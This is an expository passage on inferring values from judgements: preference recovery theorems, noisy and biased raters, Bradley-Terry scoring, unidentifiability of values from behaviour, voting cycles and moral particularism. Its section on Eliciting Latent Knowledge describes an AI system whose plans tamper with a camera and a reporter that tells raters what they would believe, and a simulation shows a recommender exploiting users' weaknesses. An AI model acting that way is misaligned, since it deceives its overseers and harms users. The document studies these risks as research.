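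The four cases above came from a teacher who already knew the answer. A learner that must choose its own questions can still get by with few of them if the class of rules is narrow enough. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a simple method for conjunctions that can only require the *presence* of features. The learner starts with the case that has every feature, which is right under all such rules, and switches the features off one at a time. This takes five questions. With all 243 candidates, the learner first has to find a breach that is right. If the rule sets a condition on every feature, only one kind of breach in 32 is right, and the search can take 31 questions.

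A rule from a short list is not always easy to teach, either. An example from Goldman and Kearns can be adapted to a lenient judge who calls every breach right, with at most one exception. There are only 33 such rules, but showing that the judge makes no exceptions takes all 32 verdicts, because each verdict rules out just one possible exception. If the learner already knows that there is exactly one exception, the verdict on that case is enough to teach the rule.

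### Choosing the next question

Serious harm is a matter of degree. Suppose it is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge excuses a breach if the harm it prevented reaches some threshold. The learner first asks about a breach that prevented harm of 0.5. If the judge says the breach was right, the threshold is at most 0.5, and the learner next asks about 0.25. Otherwise the learner next asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale.

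This is *active learning*, in which each question depends on the answers so far. Ten cases spaced evenly in advance would leave an interval of 1/11. Ten random cases would leave about 1/6 on average, if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere. Matching the ten adaptive cases would take about 2,000 random ones. Even the adaptive learner only converges on the threshold and never finds it exactly.

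Its efficiency depends on treating every answer as correct. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the judge carelessly says that 0.5 was right. The learner then searches only the lower half, where the judge correctly answers "wrong" nine times in a row, and it concludes that the threshold is just under 0.5. A question about 0.6 would have exposed the mistake, but the learner has already ruled out everything above 0.5.

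### A theorem about comparisons

Assuming that a value is one of 243 listed rules, or a single unknown threshold, is very strong, and a result in economics shows how far one can relax that assumption. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2021), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert consider an experimenter who shows a subject pairs of options and records which option the subject picks from each pair. They ask when the experimenter's estimates approach the subject's ranking of all the options, including those that never came up.

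The question only arises when there are infinitely many options. The 32 kinds of broken promise make 496 pairs, so the judge could compare them all. Suppose instead that two positive numbers describe each breach: the harm it prevented and the hours of notice the promisee had. The judge sees two breaches at a time and picks the better one.

In the theorem, a preference ranks any two options: the first is at least as good as the second, the second is at least as good as the first, or both (a tie). It must also be continuous, meaning that if the judge strictly prefers x to y, she also strictly prefers options close enough to x over options close enough to y. A preference fits the data if it never ranks a rejected option strictly above the chosen one. This is a weak requirement, because someone who picks x over y may have liked both equally, and a preference that ties everything fits any choices.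 The theorem's three assumptions have to exclude such trivial preferences.

1. *The space of options is well behaved.* The technical condition is that it is locally compact, separable and completely metrizable. Roughly, there is a measure of distance between options, a numbered list of options can come as close as one likes to every option, and no points are missing where a sequence of options closes in. Local compactness also rules out many spaces in which options vary in infinitely many independent ways. The pairs of positive numbers that describe harm and notice meet the condition.
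2. *The preferences under consideration form a closed set, and each of them is locally strict.* A preference is *locally strict* if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as near as one likes to x and y of which the first is strictly better. This rules out "thick" ties, where whole regions of options are equally good. A set of preferences is *closed* if no sequence of its members converges to a preference outside it.
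3. *The experiments are exhaustive.* The options that they use are *dense*, which means that some of them lie as close as one likes to any given option, and the judge eventually compares every pair of the options used.

Suppose that after each comparison the experimenter picks any preference in the class that fits all the judge's choices so far. If there is always at least one, the picked preferences converge to a single preference in the class, and this limit is the same whichever fitting preferences the experimenter picks. If the judge's choices come from a preference in the class, that preference is the limit.

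The estimates converge on the judge's ranking of the options. If the judge strictly prefers x to y, then from some point on every estimate ranks x, and options close enough to it, above y and options close enough to y. There may be no point after which every comparison is correct, because comparisons between options the judge values almost equally can take longer to settle, and the theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

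It is striking that the learner needs no rule for choosing among the preferences that fit. In the earlier examples everything depended on a tie-breaker such as simplicity, but here any choice leads to the same place. The proof shows why:

- The set of fitting preferences can only shrink as choices accumulate.
- Each of these sets is closed and lies inside a compact space, so if none of them is empty, at least one preference belongs to them all.
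- Two different locally strict preferences must strictly disagree about some pair of options and, by continuity, about all pairs close enough to it. Since the tested options are dense, the judge eventually compares one of those pairs, and her choice eliminates one of the two preferences.
- Exactly one preference therefore survives every test, and the sets of fitting preferences close in on it.

A judge might sort breaches only into right and wrong, treating all right breaches as equally right and all wrong ones as equally wrong. Her ranking then consists of two large ties, which violates local strictness, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem applies to values that come in degrees, such as how fair or how kind an act was. A plain threshold needs a separate argument, like the one about halving.

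### Why the class must be closed

Chambers and colleagues give an example in which every condition except closedness holds, and the estimates converge to the wrong preference. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the subject prefers larger numbers. The experimenter allows for every locally strict preference. The experiments are dense even though they never use the number 0.

For each whole number k from 2 upwards, define a utility function u_k that starts at 1, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1/k, and then rises in a straight line back to 1 at x = 1:

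u_k(x) = 1 − kx for x ≤ 1/k

u_k(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) for x > 1/k

Suppose the smallest number in the experiments so far is 0.01. Then u_100 fits every choice, because it gives larger numbers higher scores from 0.01 upwards. But it also ranks 0 joint first, with a score of 1 compared with about 0.49 for 0.5, although the subject likes 0 least. If a later experiment uses 0.001, u_100 no longer fits, but u_1000 does, and it also ranks 0 joint first.

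As k grows, these preferences converge. In the limit, larger numbers beat smaller ones, as they should, except that 0 ties with every other number. This is not the subject's preference, which ranks 0 strictly last. The limit is not locally strict either, because 0 ties with 1 but no number near 0 is strictly better than any number near 1. The proof breaks down here because the experimenter's class is not closed: it contains all the estimates but not their limit.

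Adding 0 to the experiments would not fix the problem, because finitely many tests always leave gaps. In the 2021 supplement to their paper, Chambers and colleagues give the tested numbers utilities between −1/2 and 1/2 that match the subject's choices, then insert a peak of 1 and a trough of −1 between each pair of neighbouring tested numbers. The resulting preference fits every choice. But as the tests become denser, every number comes to lie close to both a peak and a trough, and the estimates converge to total indifference, whatever the subject really prefers. The complete infinite record of choices would identify the subject's preference exactly, but estimates from ever larger finite samples need not converge to it.

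Like the grue-like rules, these erratic preferences agree with every verdict but go wrong on untested cases. A closed class excludes them by limiting how a preference can vary between the tested points. One way to get such a class is to start with comparisons on which everyone agrees. In the promise example, we could assume that one breach is strictly better than another if it prevented more harm *and* gave more notice. Chambers and colleagues prove that the preferences that respect an ordering of this kind and satisfy a weak form of transitivity form a closed class of locally strict preferences.

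The assumption leaves open how the judge trades harm against notice. She may even ignore notice, and the learner will then discover this from her choices. An earlier draft, *Preference Identification* (2017), explains why this kind of agreement is so useful. Suppose the judge strictly prefers x to y. Eventually the experiments include an option slightly worse than x in every respect and another slightly better than y in every respect, and the judge still prefers the first to the second. A transitive estimate that respects the agreed ordering must then rank x above y as well, even if the judge never compared them directly.

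Even if every estimate is transitive, the limit may contain ties that are not. For example, x may tie with y and y with z while x is better than z. Strict preference remains transitive in the limit, and somewhat tighter restrictions on the class make ties transitive too.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A careless judge may make choices that no preference in the class fits. Chambers and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, in which the experimenter draws pairs of options at random and the judge sometimes picks the worse one. The estimate is now the preference in the class that disagrees with the fewest of her choices. They call this the *Kemeny-minimizing estimator*, after a standard measure of the distance between rankings.

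The assumptions about the options and the class stay the same. The random draws must be able to reach every region, and exact ties must have probability zero. Whenever the judge is not indifferent, she must be more likely to pick the better option than the worse one. Under these conditions, the probability that the estimate lies within any given distance of her true preference approaches 1 as the number of judgements grows. The experimenter does not need to know how often the judge errs or on which pairs.

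Suppose the judge picks the better option 60% of the time on every pair, and a rival preference reverses a tenth of the pairs. In the long run, her true preference agrees with 60% of her choices. The rival agrees with 60% of her choices on the nine-tenths of pairs it ranks correctly and 40% on the rest, or 58% overall. With enough choices, a learner can detect the difference of two percentage points. If she were wrong more often than right about some kind of pair, a preference that reversed those pairs would match more of her choices than her true preference does, and the learner would mistake her error for part of her preference.

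The number of choices needed depends partly on how varied the class is. The usual measure is the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases for which every possible pattern of verdicts matches some rule in the class. For a threshold on a line it is 1. A single case can come out either way, but with two cases, no threshold makes the smaller harm a good enough excuse and the larger one not. For the 32 conjunctions that can only require features to be present, it is 5. If five breaches each lack a different feature, then any pattern of verdicts on them matches the rule that requires exactly the features missing from the condemned breaches. For all 4.3 billion sortings of the 32 kinds it is 32, since every pattern is possible.

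With preferences, the "cases" are pairs of options. If the VC dimension of the class is finite, the required number of comparisons is at most of order

(1/r(η)²) × ln(1/δ)

η is the largest error the experimenter will tolerate, measured as a distance between preferences, and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. r(η) is the smallest long-run loss of agreement with the judge's choices among preferences at least η away from hers. If the smallest loss is 0.02, as for the rival in the example, 1/r² is 2,500. If it is 0.01, 1/r² is 10,000. The number of judgements needed is less sensitive to δ, since cutting δ from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the logarithm.

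The phrase "of order" leaves out a constant, which is large in the proof. In the narrow class where the judge trades harm against notice at some fixed rate, only that rate is unknown, and the VC dimension is 1. Even so, with r = 0.02 and δ = 5%, the proof's explicit bound is about 180 million comparisons. This is a worst-case guarantee and far fewer would probably be enough, but the theorem does not show that convergence is quick.

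The guarantee is much weaker when options have more features. For options described by d features, where more of each is better, and under some further conditions, the supplement gives a bound of order 1/η^(4d + 2k), again multiplied by ln(1/δ). The number k describes how the judge's choices approach coin tosses as two options become more alike. If k is 1, halving the tolerated error η multiplies the bound by 2^10 = 1,024 with two features and by 2^22, about four million, with five.

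The second theorem holds even when the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for the broad class that allows any trade-off between harm and notice. The estimates still converge in that case, but the theorem does not give a sample size that would suffice for every preference the judge might have.

### What the frequency of a choice reveals

Chambers and colleagues assume almost nothing about how the judge's errors arise, and what they recover is an ordering. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to turn raters' choices into scores, makes a specific assumption about errors and so recovers more. It takes the probability of choosing a over b to depend only on the difference between their scores. Solving its formula for that difference gives

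r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters choose a. If they choose a 73% of the time, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

The model can be tested because the differences between scores have to add up. If raters prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, then a should be about two points ahead of c, and raters should prefer a to c about 88% of the time. If they prefer a to c only 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures.

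In this model, the raters' inconsistency helps to measure how large a difference is. If they always chose a, the order would be clear, but every sufficiently large difference would fit about equally well. Large differences are hard to measure even when raters don't always choose a, because the difference has to grow from 4.6 points to 6.9 to raise the rate at which they choose it from 99% to 99.9%.

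The formula determines only the differences between scores, so even perfect knowledge of these frequencies would not determine the zero point, and a learner could not tell a judge who condemns every breach from one who excuses most of them. The simplest way to get the missing information is to ask raters whether one of the breaches was right. Another is to have them compare breaking the promise with *keeping* it in the same situation. If "right" just means "better than the alternative", the score for keeping the promise is the zero point for that situation. The choice frequencies cannot determine whether "right" does mean that, which is a question about the value.

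The sizes of the differences also depend on the assumed formula linking scores to probabilities, since another formula would give different scores for the same frequencies. In economics, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) note in *Recovering Utility* that many utility functions can describe the same choices, and that recovering a utility is harder than recovering a preference. They show that even in theories where each preference has essentially one utility function of the approved form, utilities fitted to ever larger data sets can converge to the wrong one. Their positive results rely on choices about money, where everyone can agree that a larger payment in every circumstance is better.

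### Applying the theorems to a value

The theorems assume that there is one stable preference to find. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, doubt that this holds for moral judgements. They discuss studies in which people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how long each has waited and how many years of life each would gain. Psychological research suggests that people's first few answers to such dilemmas may be inconsistent, and that the same person may judge similar cases differently.

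Keswani and colleagues simulated judges who change their preferences after some initial comparisons by simplifying them, making them more complex, or replacing them. With few features, one of the two active-learning methods recovered well and soon outperformed choosing questions at random. With many features and a drastic change, both methods did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, because they continued to depend on the earlier answers. Active learning could still be worthwhile when the instability or noise was small. Because the judges were computer programs, the results show how instability would affect a learner, but not how unstable people are.

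In the error-free version of the theorem, either an unstable judge's choices eventually fit no preference in the class, or the preferences that fit them converge. The estimator for noisy choices always returns the preference with the fewest disagreements, so it doesn't show when no preference fits. A high number of disagreements could mean that the judge is careless, has changed her mind, or has a real preference outside the class.

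That last possibility concerns the second assumption, that the experimenter knows a class to which the preference belongs. Keswani and colleagues also simulated judges who reasoned through a short decision tree ("if she has waited more than five years, then...") while the learner considered only weighted sums of features. At best, the learner settled on the closest weighted sum and kept making a fairly large number of mistakes. Chambers and colleagues can allow a far broader class, which protects the learner against many such errors. A learner that assumes only that preventing more harm and giving more notice are better will converge on a fixed rate of exchange between the two if the judge has one, and on something else if she does not.

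But even their broad class depends on how the cases are described. If the judge cares about whether the promisee was relying on the promise, and the description omits this, the learner cannot distinguish two breaches that differ greatly to her. Continuity also requires a measure of distance under which she treats nearby cases alike. The theorem takes this measure as given, and so assumes an answer to the old question of which cases are similar. Under a measure that placed grue things close together, a preference for green things over blue ones would not be continuous.

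Finally, the tested cases must come close to every possible case. *Preference Identification* points out that if the experimenter leaves out a whole region, the subject's preferences there are very hard to gauge without stronger assumptions about the class. Such assumptions reduce the need for tests. Chambers and colleagues show that if people rank gambles by their expected utility, choices within a small region of gambles can determine the ranking of all of them. Similarly, if the judge trades harm against notice at a fixed rate, comparisons between trivial breaches are enough to reveal that rate. The learner will then apply it to a promise whose breach would save a thousand lives, but its conclusion will depend on the assumption that the rate is fixed, which the trivial cases have not tested at that scale.

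## What can be learned from judges who err or disagree?

Suppose a group of people judge the same broken promise, and each has a 60% chance of giving the correct verdict, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 75% of the time with 11 judges and about 98% of the time with 101, and the figure approaches 100% as more judges are added. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to *random* errors, which are unrelated from one judge to the next and so rarely add up to a majority.

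Averaging does not remove *systematic* errors, because many judges make them on the same cases. Suppose all the judges are too lenient with likeable people who make promises. In four cases out of five this makes no difference, and each judge is right 65% of the time. In the remaining fifth, a likeable person has wrongly broken a promise, and each judge is right only 40% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 judges is now right in only about 80% of cases, and a million judges would do no better.

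Adding judges also makes the wrong answers look more certain. A learner that starts with even odds and assumes each judge is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on a verdict by 1.5 for each vote in its lead. When the promiser is likeable, 11 judges typically split 7 to 4 for the wrong verdict, which gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 on it, while 101 judges typically split 61 to 40, which gives odds of about 5,000 to 1. The convergence theorem for careless judges avoids this only by assuming that the judges are right more often than not about every pair of options.

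A bias does much less harm if the learner knows about it. A learner that knew which promisers were likeable, and how that affected the judges, could reverse the majority's verdict in those cases and be right 98% of the time. A judge who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, if the learner knows which she is. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates irrational people to see what a learner can infer about their values, and notes earlier findings that a more accurate model of human behaviour leads to better learning. The model need not be perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact conditions for how far people can depart from the standard models before a learner draws false conclusions about what they value. But the learner still needs some basis for its model of people's mistakes.

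### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot work out both people's values and their mistakes just by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function, R, which gives the value she places on each act in each situation, and a *planner*, p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and confusion. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

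Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the earlier problem of extending a pattern to new cases does not arise.

Treat the promise judge's verdicts as her behaviour, and suppose she has now given all 32. She calls a breach right if and only if it prevented serious harm, no other way was open, and the promise was *spoken*. All of the following explanations fit:

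- She thinks writing makes a promise more binding, and her verdicts accurately reflect this.
- She thinks writing is irrelevant, but documents overawe her, so she gives the wrong verdict on four kinds of case.
- She values the exact opposite of what the first explanation attributes to her, and always gives the verdict that serves her values worst.
- She values giving whatever verdict she in fact gives.
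- She values nothing, and produces the verdicts mechanically.

The verdicts do not favour the first two, though most people would take only those seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

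A learner can infer much more about people's values if it may assume that they never make mistakes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if a person always acts optimally, observing her in well-chosen environments removes all ambiguity about her reward except harmless kinds, such as its units. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions about rationality, but the problem cannot be solved in full generality.

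A learner that has no information about the reward function can do badly. Suppose a system has to keep or break a promise, where the better act scores 1 and the worse scores −1, and it has no information about which is better. If it picks one, it may score 2 points less than it could have. If it tosses a coin, it scores 0 on average, 1 point less than the best, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the general result that, whatever such a system does, its loss on some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

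### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

A preference for simple rules helped the learner extend 20 verdicts to the other twelve kinds of promise. The same preference could also be applied here, by choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains a description of it, since one can recover the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
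2. Given that description, a few more lines of code are enough to say "she values whatever she does, and does what she values". The same goes for "she values nothing and does this anyway". These *degenerate* pairs are therefore about as short as a pair can be.
3. One can reverse both halves of any pair, so that the person values the opposite and pursues it as badly as the original planner pursued the original values well. This takes little more than two minus signs, so a sensible account of someone's values is about as simple as its exact opposite.

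Unlike the rival rules for the unjudged promises, these explanations all predict the same behaviour, so a learner can predict a person perfectly without deciding which of her acts are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe, and argue without proving, that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate bias from value, the pair would have to specify how much of each price was due to the irrelevant number. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. If settling all this took only 30 extra bits, a learner that halves a program's weight for each extra bit would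 assign the sensible pair a probability about a billion times lower than that of a degenerate one.

This is the most questionable part of the argument. A person's behaviour has causes, and the shortest description of what she does may well include what she wants and how she thinks. The sensible pair would then add hardly any length. But it would only tie with the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair, so we still could not identify it by its simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that some programming languages would make the sensible pair by far the shortest, but nobody could design such a language on purpose without already knowing which pair was sensible. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help either, because a planner that ignores values can run about as fast as the behaviour it reproduces.

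Looking inside the person's head would give more information. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently and Alice calls, so they compare cards and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Her call fits both aims, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean, and a brain has no such labels. In practice we could watch Alice play other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting what we saw would require a great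 many assumptions about people.

### Normative assumptions

They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning premises about which values a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation does not supply these premises. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. In the promise example, if we assume that writing a promise down makes no difference to how binding it is, four of the judge's verdicts are mistakes. Without that assumption, those verdicts could equally well express her values.

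Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give further examples of such assumptions. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes. A third is that the learner should disregard her unconscious prejudices and fears, because she would want it to. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, and they suspect that programmers add such assumptions without noticing, for instance when correcting "obvious" errors in the data.

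To show what is at stake, they simulate a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, such as its genre and characters, and five to tricks that keep people watching, such as cliff-hangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the probability that the user watches to the end is

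exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

A user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² points from watching a video, where Δ_R is the video's distance from the user's preferences, and zero from doing something else. The user therefore gains 6 points from a video at a distance of 0.2 and loses 6 from one at 0.4. A system that knew everything about its users and tried to keep them watching succeeded about 77% of the time, but left them worse off, with an average reward of around −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got people to watch to the end only about 46% of the time, but their average reward was around +3.

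In their simulation, Gorman and Armstrong settled the hardest question by assumption, deciding in advance that cliff-hangers exploit people and good characters please them, though some viewers surely enjoy a cliff-hanger. The formula treats preferences and weaknesses identically, so viewing records alone could not show which was which. The model does illustrate well the harm of confusing them. Gorman and Armstrong also warn that knowledge of people's irrationalities helps a system to exploit them, and conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn people's biases first and then deduce their values. Building a detailed model of how people go wrong, the obvious remedy for systematic error, is therefore riskier than it looks.

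### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

A related problem arises when raters cannot see everything that matters. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses plans whose predicted footage people would like. Under some of these plans, a thief takes the diamond and somebody tampers with the camera so that the footage looks as good as if the diamond were safe. A system that predicts such footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering, so its developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer such questions, using only cases simple enough for people to know the answers.

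At least two reporters fit this training. The *direct translator* answers from the system's own picture of the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that. The two agree on every case that people label correctly, so the developers cannot tell from those cases which one they have trained. They give different answers only when a plan fools people, which is when the developers most need a truthful answer.

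Mistakes in the labels can favour the simulator. Suppose the raters get 1% of 10,000 training cases wrong, always because the footage misled them. The simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,900. Random slips would not have this effect, because nobody could predict them from the footage. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a learner that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, whereas collecting a billion examples without an error would require a rate of about one in a billion. To reach such low rates, they propose having an AI critic point out ways in which a rater might be wrong, and having developers recheck or discard the few labels that most influence the reporter.

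Both reporters would fit even perfect labels, so researchers have looked for other ways to exclude the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could pass this test by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage. Such counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would, but they matter to Christiano and colleagues because they want a method that works in the worst case. For practical use, they suggest training many different reporters and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering.

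Suppose someone breaks a promise and stages a fake rescue to excuse it, and the raters believe him. A model that has learned to recognise prevented harm will classify the breach as wrong, while a model that has learned to predict the raters will classify it as right, even though both models match the raters' judgements on every real rescue.

### Judged good and good

Whether the diamond is in the vault does not depend on what anybody thinks, but philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of rightness. Because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", inferring "this is right" from "people judge this right" requires a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of that gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The match is not exact, because what someone values is itself a fact about her, and a learner with the right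 normative assumptions could discover it completely. Whether she valued the right things would still be a further question.

Some philosophers hold that values are independent of judgement, so that a cruel act would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. On this view, verdicts are evidence about value as thermometer readings are evidence about temperature, and a model that predicts the raters' verdicts perfectly also reproduces their errors. These philosophers can point to the many societies in which most free people accepted slavery. To learn about value from verdicts, they must assume that people are reliable about the kind of question at issue. Collecting more verdicts from the same people cannot establish this, just as rereading a thermometer cannot show that it is accurate.

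Other philosophers hold that judgement makes things valuable. On the crudest version, "right" means whatever this judge approves of, so she cannot be mistaken, and predicting her verdicts is the same task as reporting the truth. On a more plausible version, an act is right if people *would* approve of it when they were well informed, calm and impartial. Judges can then be wrong. One who excuses the staged rescue has false information, so her approval does not count. But the learner's data consist of the verdicts people gave, not those they would give under better conditions, and deciding which conditions are better requires another normative assumption. Both camps therefore need a premise that the verdicts do not supply, though they disagree about what would make it true.

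### When no single ordering exists

The judges so far have differed only because some of them were wrong. Now suppose three judges make no mistakes, but have different values. Someone has promised to help a friend move house, and a neighbour then needs urgent help. He can keep the promise, ask the friend to release him from it, or simply break it. The judges rank the options as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
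|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | keep | ask | break |
| Judge 2 | ask | break | keep |
| Judge 3 | break | keep | ask |

The third judge ranks asking last because she thinks it puts unfair pressure on the friend. Two of the three judges prefer keeping the promise to asking, two prefer asking to breaking it, and two prefer breaking it to keeping it. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a possibility Condorcet discovered. Three thousand judges divided in the same proportions would produce the same cycle, so a learner has no majority ordering to converge on in this case.

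A reward model would hide the cycle in the majority's preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-to-one majority means a score difference of about 0.69. Keeping would have to score 0.69 more than asking, asking 0.69 more than breaking, and breaking 0.69 more than keeping, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, which suggests that the judges are indifferent, although none of them is.

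Cycles may be uncommon. If three judges each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. With very many judges, the proportion rises to about 9%. Real opinions may be more orderly. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of judges never produce a cycle if the options lie on a scale and each judge likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If asking lies between keeping and breaking on such a scale, the cycle above depends on the third judge, who ranks asking last.

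In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values define no unique, static target for AI systems. People and groups want conflicting things, and he cites work that uses impossibility results from voting theory to show that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. Values also change over time, and AI systems may help change them. For instance, people who talk to AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*, because the system alters the standard by which people will later judge it.

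The claims that the target is not unique and that it is not static need separate answers. Because people disagree, their actual values, taken together, may not determine one ordering. Someone who thinks values are independent of judgement can accept this and reply that some of the people are wrong. Values that change over time can still be definite at each moment, so judgements collected this year might specify this year's values and then go out of date. The system's own influence on people's opinions is harder to deal with, because developers who update the system with new judgements may be collecting opinions it helped to produce. Großmann does accept that examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour can specify a narrow target, such as avoiding toxic language.

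*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found disagreement among 1,500 people in 75 countries who wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of them, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other given value. Some of those who asked for truthfulness meant that a system should cite sources, others that it should give expert opinion, and a few that it should include unpopular views. The percentages probably understate agreement, since the answers averaged only 40 words and people may have cared about values they did not mention. The different meanings of "truthfulness" are a more serious difficulty for a learner, because they would lead to different verdicts on the same response. People also disagreed outright about some features, such as strict guardrails, which some wanted and others rejected.

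### Separate values or shared principles

One reply is to learn each person's values separately. Each of the three judges in the example has a perfectly consistent ranking, so a separate learner could converge on each ranking. This requires more judgements, because 30,000 verdicts from 1,000 people amount to only 30 each. It also doesn't separate a person's values from her mistakes, and it works poorly when an act affects several people. The promiser's assistant might approve a breach that the friend's assistant condemns. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", under which people can adapt a system to their liking as long as it respects certain rules of their community, but somebody then has to decide on those rules.

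The other reply is to look for principles that people can accept despite their different values. Großmann attributes a version of this to Gabriel and Keeling, who propose that AI systems follow principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one system of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

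The three judges show why this objection has some force. Suppose they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. Keeping beats asking, asking beats breaking, and breaking beats keeping, so the option left until last always wins, and whoever sets the order decides the result.

But the judges might still agree to draw lots for the order, since none of them would know whom the draw would favour. They could all accept the outcome as fair, even those who would have ranked the options differently. The judges would have reached this decision together, though, and a learner could not have worked it out beforehand from any number of their judgements.

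## Do the cases that fall under a value share a pattern?

Learners in the promise example could find the judge's rule from a few verdicts because the same two features settle every case and always count the same way. *Moral particularists* doubt that real values work like this. They hold that whether an act is right depends on the features that matter in its own situation, and that no general principle determines the answer. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends an especially radical version of this view. John McDowell, who inspired many particularists but didn't generally call himself one, wrote that a person who knows what to do is "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way".

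Chappell (2005) points out in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* that particularists must claim more than that circumstances alter cases. Nearly everyone agrees that you may break a lunch promise to help the victim of a road accident. A believer in principles can easily explain this by saying that the promise still counts in favour of going to lunch, but the victim's need outweighs it. Dancy denies that a promise must always count in favour of keeping it.

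### Reasons that change direction

The main ground for particularism is *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and in some settings is a reason to keep quiet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, lying normally counts against an act but may count in favour of it in a bluffing game, because it makes the game more fun. And a promise to do something immoral may give no reason to do it.

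Some philosophers reply that lying always counts against an act, even in the bluffing game, where the players' enjoyment outweighs it. But even if holism is true, it doesn't rule out principles, because a rule may determine whether a feature counts for an act, against it or not at all. For example, Immanuel Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with his supreme principle of morality, and otherwise counts for nothing.

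The promise example allows a more extreme case. Suppose a breach is right if and only if an odd number of the five features is present. Adding any one feature, such as preventing serious harm, then makes a wrong breach right in eight of the 16 combinations of the other features, and a right breach wrong in the other eight. Nobody would accept this as a moral view, but it is holism taken as far as it can go, and its principle is short and has no exceptions.

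Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that held would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were just being a pleasure free of malice, for example, the principle that such pleasures are good would be no accident, even though pleasure would count in some cases and not in others. So particularists need something stronger than holism.

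### Shapelessness

The stronger claim is that values are *shapeless*. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines this as the thesis that the acts a moral word correctly applies to have no non-moral property in common. Wrong acts include killings, lies and thefts, and on this view all they have in common is that they are wrong.

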